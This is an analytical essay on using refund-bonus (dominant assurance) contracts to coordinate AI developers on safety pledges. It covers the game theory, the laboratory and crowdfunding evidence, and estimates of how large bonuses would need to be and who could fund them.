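The subsidy makes success worth having, but a developer that expects the pledge to fail still loses 0.5 by signing. When success is worth 3, only the subsidy and the refund bonus together get all five developers to sign for certain, and this combination costs the sponsor 10.

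But if success was already worth 10 to each developer, the sponsor would pay 10 for something that a bonus alone could have secured at no cost. Developers therefore have a reason to understate how much they value safety when they negotiate with a sponsor.

### Sharing a fixed bonus budget

Tabarrok's contract lets people say only yes or no. In Zubrickas (2014), *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, contributors choose how much to give, and the sponsor sets aside a fixed budget *B* for bonuses. If the contributions fall short of the target, each contributor gets back what he gave, plus a share of the budget in proportion to it:

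bonus = (own contribution ÷ total contributions) × *B*

Everyone giving nothing is not an equilibrium, because one person could give a dollar and collect the whole bonus budget. Others then compete for a share by contributing, which pushes the total up to the target. The project then goes ahead and nobody gets a bonus.

The budget can't be too large, because someone who gives slightly less than he planned can make the project fail and collect. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, restate the condition. Let *H* be the target, and suppose the contributions add up to exactly that. A contributor who values the project at *v* and gives *x* gets *v* − *x* if it succeeds. If he gives a little less, he gets almost (*x* ÷ *H*) × *B*. He therefore has no reason to hold back as long as

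*x* ≤ *v* × *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Adding this up over all the contributors shows that the budget *B* can't exceed the project's total value minus its cost. Above that limit, there is no equilibrium in which people choose definite amounts. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) state in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* that the project always goes ahead in equilibrium as long as the bonus pool is no larger than the project's net value.

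This version suits a pledge in which developers choose how long to pause. In the earlier example, five developers shared 24 months of pausing at a total cost of 16. If success is worth 10 to each and signing is free, which simplifies the arithmetic, the budget can be at most 50 − 16 = 34. With a budget of 4, no developer will bear a cost of more than 8, which is a 12-month pause. The developers could still quarrel over how to divide the 24 months, since many divisions remain possible. With a budget of 34, no developer will bear more than 3.2, so the only equilibrium is for each to pause for 4.8 months.

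If the developers valued success differently, a budget at the limit would make each one's burden proportional to its gain. Economists call such shares *Lindahl prices*. This proportionality is attractive, but it requires the sponsor to promise more than twice what the pauses cost and to know exactly how much each developer values success. If the sponsor overestimated the total value and promised 35, the developers would prefer to fall one day short of the target.

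### What carries over to a yes-or-no pledge

If every developer makes the same six-month pledge, Zubrickas's formula divides the budget equally among the signatories. With a budget of 4, a lone signatory would receive 4, two would receive 2 each, and four would receive 1 each. This protects a developer that expects to sign alone better than a fixed bonus of 1 does, and the sponsor's maximum liability is the same. But the sponsor owes the full 4 even if only one company signs.

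The proportional shares and the strict limit on the budget don't carry over to safety pledges, because a developer can't sign part of a pledge. With a threshold of five, signing is still dominant at a bonus of 7, even though a signatory would get 6.5 if the pledge failed and only 5.5 if it succeeded. The signatory would prefer failure, but it would lose the bonus by refusing to sign, so it can only hope that another developer refuses or pay one to do so.

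A fixed budget also doesn't encourage anyone to sign early. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, point out that Zubrickas's bonus is worth as much on the last day as on the first, so contributors who can watch the total grow all wait for the deadline. They call this a *race condition* and propose paying earlier contributors more. A sponsor could offer developers 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 in order of signing. These add up to the same 4, and each covers the signing cost.

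### When each developer knows only its own payoff

Tabarrok also analyses a version in which people know what the good is worth to them but not what it is worth to others. Each then follows a cut-off rule, accepting if his own value is high enough. If *P*ₐ is the chance of success when he accepts and *P*ᵣ the chance when he rejects, he accepts when

(1 − *P*ₐ) × *F* + *P*ₐ × (*V* − *S*) ≥ *P*ᵣ × *V*

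A larger bonus lowers the cut-off, so more people accept, but success is no longer certain. If the group is large and values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximising entrepreneur designs a contract that succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor seeking a delay rather than a profit would choose different terms, so this success rate is not a forecast for AI pledges.

Suppose success is worth 10 to each of the five developers with a probability of 80%, and 3 otherwise. With a bonus of 1, those that gain 10 sign and those that gain 3 refuse. A threshold of five then succeeds about 33% of the time and a threshold of four about 74%, as in the earlier example with a one-in-five chance of reluctance. The lower threshold also cuts the sponsor's expected payment from 2.4 to 0.7, so giving up dominance is worth it here.

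Bonus hunting becomes a problem when sceptics are common. If each developer has only a 50% chance of gaining 10 from the pledge and all five must sign, a sceptic can reasonably expect someone else to refuse, and so may sign to collect the bonus. In equilibrium, sceptics sign about 41% of the time. The pledge then takes effect about 18% of the time, although all five developers want it only 3% of the time. More than four in five successful pledges therefore bind at least one developer that hoped for failure, which an organiser would miss by counting only successes.

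A refund bonus that is too high may make success less likely. In Cason and Zubrickas (2019), *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, the bonus is a percentage of each contribution. When the project turns out to be worth only a little more than it costs, contributors prefer to miss the target narrowly and collect the bonus. With a 10% bonus, this happens if the project's total value is less than 110% of its cost.

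*Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a forum post, expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above a minimum amount. This is less of a problem with frontier developers, since a sponsor can study five companies more closely than five thousand households. Each signature also matters more in a small group. If a pledge needs a majority and each party has an even chance of signing, exactly three of five sign 31% of the time, which makes each of the three pivotal, while exactly 51 of 101 sign only about 8% of the time.

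Lattimer and Zubrickas show that a fundraiser can offer bonuses without expecting to lose money, even when values are private and some campaigns fail, by charging more when a campaign succeeds. Suppose a contributor who joins expects the campaign to succeed 80% of the time, and the plain contract charges $80 on success. With a $10 bonus for failure, the fundraiser can charge $82.50. The contributor's expected payment is $64 either way, so the same people join and the fundraiser's expected revenue doesn't change. The sponsor of a safety pledge has no such price to raise, so it would have to find the expected 2.4 or 0.7 elsewhere.

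## How these contracts have performed in experiments and real campaigns

In theory, a sponsor who sets the terms correctly never has to pay a refund bonus. But people hesitate, misjudge one another and leave decisions to the last minute, so it takes trials to find out how often a bonus turns a failing campaign into a successful one and what it costs the sponsor.

Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, refunds contributors when a project misses its target but pays them no bonus. By October 2018, 36% of its 420,650 projects had reached their targets, according to Cason and Zubrickas. Of the failed projects, 21% raised nothing and another 63% raised no more than a fifth of what they needed. Many presumably deserved to fail, but we would also expect this pattern if people avoid campaigns that they think others will avoid.

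The refund alone may not encourage people much. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that average contributions were only slightly higher with automatic refunds after a failure than with no refunds. Refunds that were optional after a failure did relatively poorly. In the flood example, the mayor's announcement reduces a villager's possible loss from 100 to 0, but this experiment suggests the villager might still stay home.

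### Students with a two-minute deadline

Cason and Zubrickas published the first experiment on refund bonuses in 2017. The subjects contributed at the same time and knew the project's total value, and the bonuses were large, at 25%, 50% or 75% of a contribution. In groups of ten, 20–30% of campaigns succeeded without a bonus, and significantly more succeeded with one. The success rate fell when the bonus was very high, as the theory predicts. The subjects broadly followed their incentives but made systematic errors.

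Cason and Zubrickas's 2019 experiment was more like a real crowdfunding site. They put 120 Purdue University students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, worth $6 in real money. Students knew privately what the project was worth to them, which was between 20 and 100. They could watch the total rise and add to their contributions, but could not withdraw money. In some rounds the group had one project to fund, and in others it had two.

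When students could fund two projects, about 30% of campaigns succeeded without a bonus, 49% with a 10% bonus, and nearly 60% with a 20% bonus. With a single project, 58% succeeded without a bonus, and adding one made no significant difference. The bonus apparently helped when students had to guess which project the others would support. In 57 cases, a group chose between a project with a bonus and one without and funded only one, which was the project with the bonus 44 times.

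So a bonus might achieve little if developers had only one pledge to consider. In late 2026, though, they had several proposals to consider, including Pachocki's capability limits and Amodei's common standards. A sponsor could use a bonus to draw attention to one proposal, but this might draw support away from a better one.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reused the two-project version to test when to pay the bonus. One treatment paid a 20% bonus on any contribution, and another paid it only on contributions made in the first minute. The data came from 280 students, including 80 from the 2019 experiment. Amounts in the table are in experimental dollars.

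| | No bonus | 20% at any time | 20% in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a campaign failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus paid, over all campaigns | – | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

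Both bonuses clearly did better than none, but the difference between their success rates could be due to chance. The 620 campaigns also provide less evidence than 620 independent ones would, because each group played many rounds and each version had only ten to thirteen groups. Tabarrok's summary in *Better Crowdfunding* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) gives a success rate of about 30% without a bonus, which is closer to the 2019 experiment's result than to this one's.

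The early bonus was meant to stop people from waiting. Some students did contribute before the deadline, although Damle and colleagues had predicted that contributors who can see the total would all hold back until then. Halfway through, campaigns with the any-time bonus had raised 165 of the 300 on average. But the last of the money tended to arrive very late. In the 2019 experiment, the median successful campaign reached its target in second 119 of 120. Practice made this worse in the 2021 experiment, where success rates fell in later rounds as more students left their contributions to the final seconds and misjudged what the others would do.

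A campaign is almost sure to succeed once a single person would gain by paying the entire remaining amount. Without a bonus, 65% of campaigns reached that point. With the any-time bonus, 94% did, but typically with only ten seconds left. With the early bonus, 89% did, typically with about a minute left.

### What the bonuses cost

When a campaign failed, the sponsor owed about 54 on average (18% of the target) with the any-time bonus and about 39 with the early bonus. These amounts were high partly because the failed campaigns came close to their target. The average failed campaign with an any-time bonus had raised about 271 of the 300 it needed, so the sponsor owed a bonus on almost the full amount. A comparable near miss for a pledge that needs four developers would be getting three.

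According to the experiment's calculations, a fundraiser can recover the bonuses by setting the target above the project's cost. The any-time bonus left the fundraiser worse off than no bonus at both costs in the table, although more campaigns succeeded. When the project cost 273, the early bonus left the fundraiser better off by 1.0, but that difference is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to say that the early bonus and no bonus did about equally well.

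The 2019 experiment includes a similar calculation for a crowdfunding platform that keeps 5% of the money from successful campaigns. To earn as much as it would without bonuses, the platform would have to charge successful campaigns a further 6.2% to cover a 10% bonus, or 10.5% to cover a 20% bonus. A safety pledge's sponsor collects no money when the pledge succeeds and so cannot break even in these ways.

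Cason and colleagues also tried fixed bonuses for anyone who contributed at least 30, which is closer to paying for a signature. A bonus of 3 led to success in 50% of campaigns, and a bonus of 6 in 63%. When only the first five people to contribute that much could receive the bonus of 6, the success rate was 48%. The sponsor paid about 15 per campaign with or without this limit, because the limit reduced the number of people he owed but more campaigns failed. Each version had only four groups, so the exact figures may not replicate, but a sponsor who plans to reward only the first few signatories should budget for more failures.

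A more serious limitation for AI safety pledges is that the 2019 and 2021 experiments tested only projects that were worth funding. Each project was worth at least 469 to its group and cost 300. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when some participants would lose if the project succeeded and sign only to collect the bonus.

### When people can only say yes or no

Experiments in which people can only accept or refuse are closer to a developer's choice. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas ran one on the game with a buyer and several owners, where an owner can earn more by holding out, as the fifth developer can in a four-of-five pledge. Marginal Revolution reports that by the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35% higher with a bonus than without, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

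That is a much larger improvement than the theory predicts for the five-developer example, where a bonus raises the chance of success only from 79% to 81% if each developer signs at random. The experiment's different payoffs may explain the gap. Owners without a bonus may also have become discouraged and stopped accepting, and the 79% figure does not allow for developers doing the same.

Other experiments have tested the threshold without a bonus. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2013) compared a rule that required everyone in a group to join with weaker rules that required only some to join. The weaker rules did not get more agreements started, so Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt favour unanimity. This result seems to count against a threshold of four, but the experiment can't test Kohnz's argument for a lower threshold, because that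 argument depends on there being parties that would never join, and all the subjects stood to gain from full participation.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, let groups first vote on how many members an agreement needed to take effect. People who cared only about their own earnings should have voted for the most efficient number and then reached it. The subjects' behaviour better fitted a model in which some people dislike inequality enough to demand more members than efficiency requires, or to block an agreement that would let others free-ride. A company's board might react the same way to a pledge that let one rival carry on training, even if the company would gain by signing.

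### A bonus as a sign of confidence

A sponsor who offers a large bonus is betting that the pledge will succeed, so people who receive the offer may infer that the sponsor is confident. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested this with 168 students in *Signaling Quality* (working paper 2024, published in *Management Science* in 2025). Some students played entrepreneurs who knew whether their project was good, and others played investors who usually didn't know. A project went ahead only if both of its investors put in $1. A good project then paid each of them $3, while a bad one lost their money. An investor who stayed out earned a guaranteed $1.50.

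If only one investor joined, he got his dollar back, plus a $1 bonus if the project had one. Entrepreneurs decided whether to offer the bonus in some sessions, and the computer assigned bonuses at random in the others. Good projects succeeded 46% of the time when entrepreneurs chose and 17.5% when the computer did, while bad projects succeeded about 13% of the time either way. Entrepreneurs offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, so the investors were right to take an offer as a sign that a project was more likely to be good.

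The sponsor of a safety pledge could send a similar signal if it had first asked all five developers in confidence whether they would sign. Its willingness to risk the bonuses would suggest to each developer that the others were likely to sign. This would work only if the sponsor was risking its own money and could have chosen not to. A foundation's offer would reveal very little if it had to spend the money on bonuses anyway.

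In the random sessions, investing paid 50 cents less on average than staying out, even with a bonus and whatever the other investor did. Students still invested in 59% of the projects with a bonus, compared with about 25% of those without one (leaving out projects they knew to be bad). So people will accept a contract with a bonus even when they would do better to refuse it, and an organiser can't assume that everyone who signs for a bonus has worked out what they would give up if it succeeds.

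### A book review that fell one funder short

Real dominant assurance contracts have been few and small. In 2019 Cason and Zubrickas wrote that no crowdfunding platform yet offered refund bonuses. Some individuals have tried the idea themselves. One offered to review Steven Pinker's book *The Sense of Style* if at least ten people sent $20 each. If fewer did, each would get a refund plus a $5 bonus. Nine people paid, most of them after a popular economics blog mentioned the offer, so the person who made the offer owed $45 in bonuses and did not have to write the review.

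The writer took the result as a near miss, and suspected that some of the funders had joined for the novelty or because they expected the offer to fail. In Tabarrok's model, however, exactly one person too few will accept if the good is worth less to people than its price, which here means nine. The nine funders could therefore have wanted the $5 rather than the review, and the result alone can't distinguish this from bad luck among people who wanted the review.

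One campaign is too few to estimate a failure rate. But according to the Foresight Institute talk, sponsors have had to pay about a third of the time. That is close to the students' results in 2021, when 33% of campaigns with the early bonus and 40% of those with the any-time bonus failed. Sponsors can therefore expect to pay fairly often, even when the project is worthwhile.

### From students to developers

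Tabarrok, who invented refund bonuses and co-authored most of the laboratory tests of them, sums up those tests on Marginal Revolution with the words "they work!" At least three of the experiments used students at one university. The results are peer-reviewed and shouldn't be dismissed for these reasons, but they aren't independent.

The largest gap between the laboratory and a safety pledge is that the students could not cheat. When a campaign reached its target, the computer took their money. The experiments therefore cover the decision to sign and leave out the decision to comply, which is the harder one for a developer. (Experiments with forfeitable deposits come closer to it.)

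Doubts about compliance also affect the decision to sign. In the pledge that needs all five developers to sign, suppose one cheater would destroy the whole gain of 10. A developer that signs and complies gets 5.5 if its rivals are honest and loses 4.5 if one of them cheats. Once the other four have signed, it should refuse if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 55%. The refund bonus doesn't change this figure, because the sponsor pays only when too few sign, so a bonus that worked well with students could fail completely among companies that don't trust one another.

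The stakes in the experiments were far smaller than an AI developer's, though this may matter less than it seems. A typical contribution in the crowdfunding experiments was worth about 60 cents and a 20% bonus on it about 12 cents, and that was enough to change what students did. A developer would presumably compare the bonus with its own costs in the same way. But a company decides through executives, lawyers and directors, who may ignore a bonus too small to be worth their time. They may also make fewer mistakes than a student with two seconds left, which would remove part of the benefit of an early bonus.

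There are also fewer developers, and they know one another. Five companies may find it easier to coordinate than ten students who could see only contributions on a screen, in which case the bonus would help less. But a pledge may be worthless without the developer that has the best model, and nobody in the experiments with larger groups was indispensable. A project was worth at most 100 to any one person, a third of the target, and the others could make up for anyone who gave nothing.

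The success rates therefore shouldn't be applied to AI safety pledges, though developers will probably also tend to wait before signing. A developer has more reason to wait than a student did, since over several weeks it may learn about its rivals' models as well as their intentions. Near misses also seem likely, because a bonus attracts signatures up to the threshold but does much less to secure the last one.

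### A closer test

A better experiment would put people in groups of five, give them unequal costs and let them talk before they sign. Once enough had signed, each signer would decide in private whether to comply, and the others would discover a breach only some of the time. A few participants should lose if the pledge succeeds, so that bonus hunting can occur. The experimenter could compare thresholds of four and five, each with and without a bonus.

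Testing whether a bonus raises the success rate would be affordable. An experiment in which each group plays once would need about 150 groups with a bonus and 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 44% to 60%, roughly the increase seen with the any-time bonus in 2021. Paying those 1,500 people about $25 each, as the Purdue students earned, would cost about $37,500. Comparing two thresholds properly would take about twice as many people.

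Simulated subjects would be cheaper than human ones, but they are hard to trust. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, had language models play several games, including the one about bonuses as signals. In the strategic games, the models behaved like human subjects only when the prompts both explained the experimental design and guided the models' reasoning. Researchers can check that guidance against existing human results, but a new experiment has none. Simulations might still help researchers find confusing instructions before real people see them.

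Laboratory experiments can't recreate the position of a company that might lose its lead, so the organiser could also run a trial with the developers themselves. The duty would have to be small enough that failure did little harm. The organiser could offer the other developers a contract to adopt Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model in AI research, with a threshold, a modest bonus and an outside check. The trial would show who signed early, who waited for the others, and whether those who signed kept to the rule. A single trial couldn't show whether the bonus made the difference, because nobody would know what the same companies would have done without it.

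## Sizing and paying for a refund bonus

In the crowdfunding experiments, a bonus of a few cents changed students' behavior, but Anthropic takes in more than a billion dollars a week. The size of the bonus such a company would need depends mainly on whether it wants the pledge to succeed.

### A developer that would gain

If a developer expects to be better off under the pledge, the bonus only has to exceed the developer's cost of signing. If each company spends $5 million on lawyers and executives' time, which is a guess, a $6 million bonus would be enough. With a threshold of five signatories, the sponsor could owe at most four bonuses, or $24 million. A board might ignore a $6 million bonus, which is less than an hour's revenue for Anthropic, but a board that wants the pledge needs little encouragement.

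Investors could make signing more expensive. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If having signed a failed pledge lowered that value by 0.01%, shareholders would lose $130 million, and the sponsor's maximum liability would rise to more than half a billion dollars. There is no sign of this yet. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, though that is weak evidence.

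A sponsor can cap its liability with a fixed budget and still reward early signatories. Damle and colleagues compare several formulas for doing this as a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In the formula that they found cheapest to run, each contributor gets some extra credit for being early, and the credit shrinks by a constant factor from one contributor to the next. If every signature counts as 1 and the extra credit starts at 1 and halves each time, the *i*th of *n* signatories gets

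bonus = *B* × (1 + (½)^(*i* − 1)) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With a budget *B* of $30 million and four signatories, the bonuses are $10 million, $7.5 million, $6.25 million and about $5.6 million. Each covers the $5 million cost of signing, and the total stays below $30 million no matter how many companies sign.

### A developer that would lose

Now suppose a developer expects to be worse off by *L* if the pledge takes effect, even after counting its benefit from a safer industry. All five developers must sign, and this one thinks the other four will do so with probability *p*. If it refuses, the pledge fails and it gets nothing. If it signs, it collects the bonus *F* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. Ignoring the small cost of signing, it signs only if

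*F* ≥ *pL* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The table gives the smallest sufficient bonus when *L* is $1 billion.

| Developer's estimate of *p* | Smallest bonus | Sponsor's expected payout to that developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11 billion | $0.10 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 75% | $3 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 90% | $9 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 99% | $99 billion | $0.99 billion |

The required bonus rises with *p* because the developer collects it only when the pledge fails. If *p* is 90%, the developer would lose $1 billion in nine cases out of ten and collect the bonus in the tenth, so the bonus must cover nine losses. If success were certain, no bonus would be large enough.

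This makes a refund bonus a poor way to win over the last holdout. Each rival that signs makes success more likely, so the organiser needs a larger bonus to persuade the remaining developer. A developer that signs for the bonus is also betting that the pledge will fail (the bonus hunting described earlier), and will regret signing if everyone else signs too.

The sponsor's expected payout is much smaller than its maximum liability. At the smallest sufficient bonus, the expected payout is *pL*, which never exceeds the developer's loss, but the sponsor must still be able to pay the full $9 billion. If it had to offer all five developers the same bonus, it could owe $36 billion, although with a 10% chance of failure it would expect to pay only about $3.6 billion.

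The expected payout also depends on how accurately the developer estimates the pledge's chance of success. According to the Foresight Institute talk, about a third of past contracts failed. If a developer believed the pledge had a 90% chance of success and insisted on a $9 billion bonus, but the actual chance was two-thirds, the sponsor would expect to pay that developer $3 billion.

Paying the reluctant developer $1 billion on success would cost the same $0.9 billion on average at *p* = 90%, and the sponsor would never need more than $1 billion. The developer would also stop hoping for failure. If the sponsor had to pay all five developers the same amount, the success payment would cost $4.5 billion on average, somewhat more than the refund bonus, but its maximum cost would be $5 billion, compared with $36 billion for the bonus. A sponsor without enormous reserves should therefore use a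 refund bonus to cover signing costs and a success payment to cover *L*.

### What a delay might cost

Anthropic's accounts are the best source for estimating *L* because the company does little besides AI. Google and Meta combine AI with much larger businesses, and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. At that rate, it takes in $7.8 billion in six weeks and $34 billion in six months. But a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, so it risks its growth rather than all of this revenue.

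Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of $6.9 billion. The quarterly increase then fell to about $5.4 billion. If it stays there and depends entirely on new models, delaying them by six weeks would lower revenue by about $2.5 billion a quarter, or $9.9 billion over a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the lost income would be about $6.5 billion for a six-week delay and about $28 billion for a six-month delay.

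Those figures would be too high if growth came mostly from new customers for existing models. If only a quarter of the growth depended on the delayed model, the losses would be $1.6 billion and $7.1 billion. The original figures would be too low if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, which would raise the losses to about $21 billion and $69 billion. That would require nearly $195 billion of revenue over the next four quarters, which looks unlikely after the recent slowdown. Still, Understanding AI points out that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments, so its executives may be planning on similar growth.

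Anthropic's compute bill provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, which comes to $1.4 billion for six weeks. Anthropic would owe most of this money even if the machines stood idle. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that 70% by value of the $630 billion in compute deals it counted were non-cancellable. It also reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half, but that figure is little help because Anthropic rents most of its computers.

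The cost is also growing. In November Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, about $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If two-thirds of that $70 billion again went to research, six weeks of research would cost $5.4 billion and six months $23 billion, fairly close to the estimates based on steady growth.

| Method | Six weeks | Six months |
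|---|---|---|
| Research compute at its cost in the first half of 2026 | $1.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Research compute at the coming year's commitments | $5.4 billion | $23 billion |
| Steady growth, a quarter of it postponed | $1.6 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Steady growth, all of it postponed | $6.5 billion | $28 billion |
| Growth of 47% a quarter, all of it postponed | $21 billion | $69 billion |

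The rows are alternative measures of the same loss. Anthropic pays for the compute whether or not it trains, so its loss from not training is the income the model would have earned. Adding the compute cost to that income would count the loss twice.

All these figures leave out savings. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had too little compute to meet demand, and Hindustan Times reports that it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. During a pause, it could use some of its training machines to meet that demand. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If Anthropic used a fifth of six weeks' research compute to serve customers and earned revenue at the same rate, it would gain about $1.5 billion after partner fees and marketing, nearly enough to cancel the $1.6 billion estimate. However,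 the additional customers may bring in less revenue than the average customer.

A delay also needn't stop all research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's smaller-scale experiments were continuing and would make up for part of the lost time. But some costs outlast the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

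So *L* for six weeks could be close to zero or $20 billion. The amounts below come from applying the bonus formula to one reluctant developer, using the steady-growth estimates of $6.5 billion and $28 billion and ignoring what the developer gains from safety.

| | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $6.5 billion | $59 billion |
| Six months | $28 billion | $255 billion |

OpenAI's loss might be similar. The Paypers reports, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year. That would raise its quarterly revenue by about $5 billion. A sponsor should expect either company to cite the larger estimates, since exaggerating *L* could get it a bigger payment.

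### Lost revenue and lost lead

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In the same period Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the episode shows that a company can lose much of its lead without a visible fall in revenue.

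In a joint pause, by contrast, all five developers lose some growth but keep their positions. The table estimates lost growth, so its figures suit a pledge with a threshold of five better than one that lets a strong rival stay out.

If a lab pauses and loses its lead to a rival that keeps training, the damage can continue long after the pause. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many large clients had no long-term contracts. Losing a quarter of its current revenue to a rival would cost Anthropic about $17 billion a year. Its exposure is probably smaller now because, according to Tully, the number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to the company rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

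Even a unanimous pledge leaves outsiders free to catch up. The Associated Press reports Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up at most about a quarter of that lead, whereas a six-month pause would use up at least half and possibly all of it. *L* therefore probably grows faster than the length of the pause, and the six-month estimates, which are based on lost growth alone, may be too low. Each 1% that investors cut from a $1.3 trillion market value because of a lost lead would add $13 billion to *L*.

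### Who could pay

The $24 million needed for willing developers is within reach of many sponsors. The billions needed for reluctant ones are not.

**Philanthropies.** Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion in grants to all its causes over about a decade. It could set aside $24 million, or even $100 million, but it couldn't promise $6.5 billion. Anthropic's seven founders could give much more. The Paypers values their combined stake at about $150 billion at the offer price, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But rivals might hesitate to accept a bonus from Anthropic's owners, because Anthropic could cause the pledge to fail or benefit if it succeeded.

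**The OpenAI Foundation** is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Later funding rounds have changed both figures. Most of this wealth is in shares that the foundation can't easily sell before OpenAI goes public, and selling many of them could weaken its influence. But its offer would be a strong signal, because if OpenAI refused to sign, its own parent would have to pay the four rivals that signed.

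**Governments.** The US government could afford any amount in these tables. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, more than the $36 billion maximum in the earlier example. But a US agency generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and UA.News describes President Trump as sceptical of calls to slow down. A group of smaller governments could fund the $24 million version without waiting for the US.

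An insurer would be unlikely to sponsor a pledge itself, but it could take over a sponsor's risk for a fee. In 2014 Berkshire Hathaway insured an American mortgage company's $1 billion prize for correctly predicting every game of a college basketball tournament. If a pledge offered $24 million of bonuses and had a one-in-three chance of failing, the premium would have to exceed the expected payout of $8 million. The insurer would probably charge much more than that or refuse, because a single executive can decide whether a pledge fails and may have decided before the insurer sets the price. The odds of a perfect basketball prediction can be calculated fairly well.

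### A pool that the developers fund themselves

The developers have more cash than any likely philanthropic sponsor. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its listing and a private placement then raised more than $107 billion, including the founders' share sales. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in June. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from investors, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

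Much of this money is already committed. Anthropic's commitments are nearly seven times the cash it held in September. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to audited figures that reached the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, treats those figures as reported rather than filed. Even so, a pool large enough to cover signing costs would be a tiny expense for either company.

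Suppose each of the five developers puts $24 million into a pool before deciding whether to sign. If all sign, or none do, they get their money back. Otherwise, those that signed get their own money back and share what the others paid in. If one developer refuses, the other four each receive a $6 million bonus, the same amount as before, without an outside sponsor to fund it.

A pool also makes refusal costly, which an ordinary refund bonus doesn't do. If refusing costs a developer *D*, it will sign when

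*F* ≥ (*pL* − *D*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *L* is $1 billion and *p* is 90%, a $500 million cost for refusing cuts the necessary bonus from $9 billion to $4 billion. If each developer deposits more than *L*, signing is its better choice whatever the others do, because it would lose more by refusing than by complying even if the other four sign.

A reluctant developer will stay out of the pool from the beginning because it can foresee that it will later have to choose between losing *D* and losing *L*. The pool might work if the companies agreed to it well before they knew who would be ahead when the pledge began, as in Kohnz's model. A government could also make contributions compulsory. Without either, the pool could help willing developers coordinate, but it wouldn't persuade a company that expects to lose to join. Lawyers would also have to consider whether competitors may pay one another on these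 terms.

### Compute, contracts and lighter rules

A sponsor short of cash could offer something else instead. Compute is the most attractive option, because developers short of capacity may value it at more than it costs. Tom's Hardware reports that short-term capacity usually costs Anthropic more per unit than its long-term deals, so a cloud company that promised capacity at short notice could be more useful to Anthropic than a foundation offering the same value in cash.

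But if the pledge failed, the sponsor would be giving developers more compute to train models. Restricting the chips to safety research would not help much. Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so if a sponsor provided 10,000 chips for safety work, the company could move 10,000 of its own chips to training. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to require signatories to spend more on safety than they had planned, and outsiders can't easily tell what they had planned. The sponsor would also have to keep the chips available until the closing date, unless it could rent them out in the meantime.

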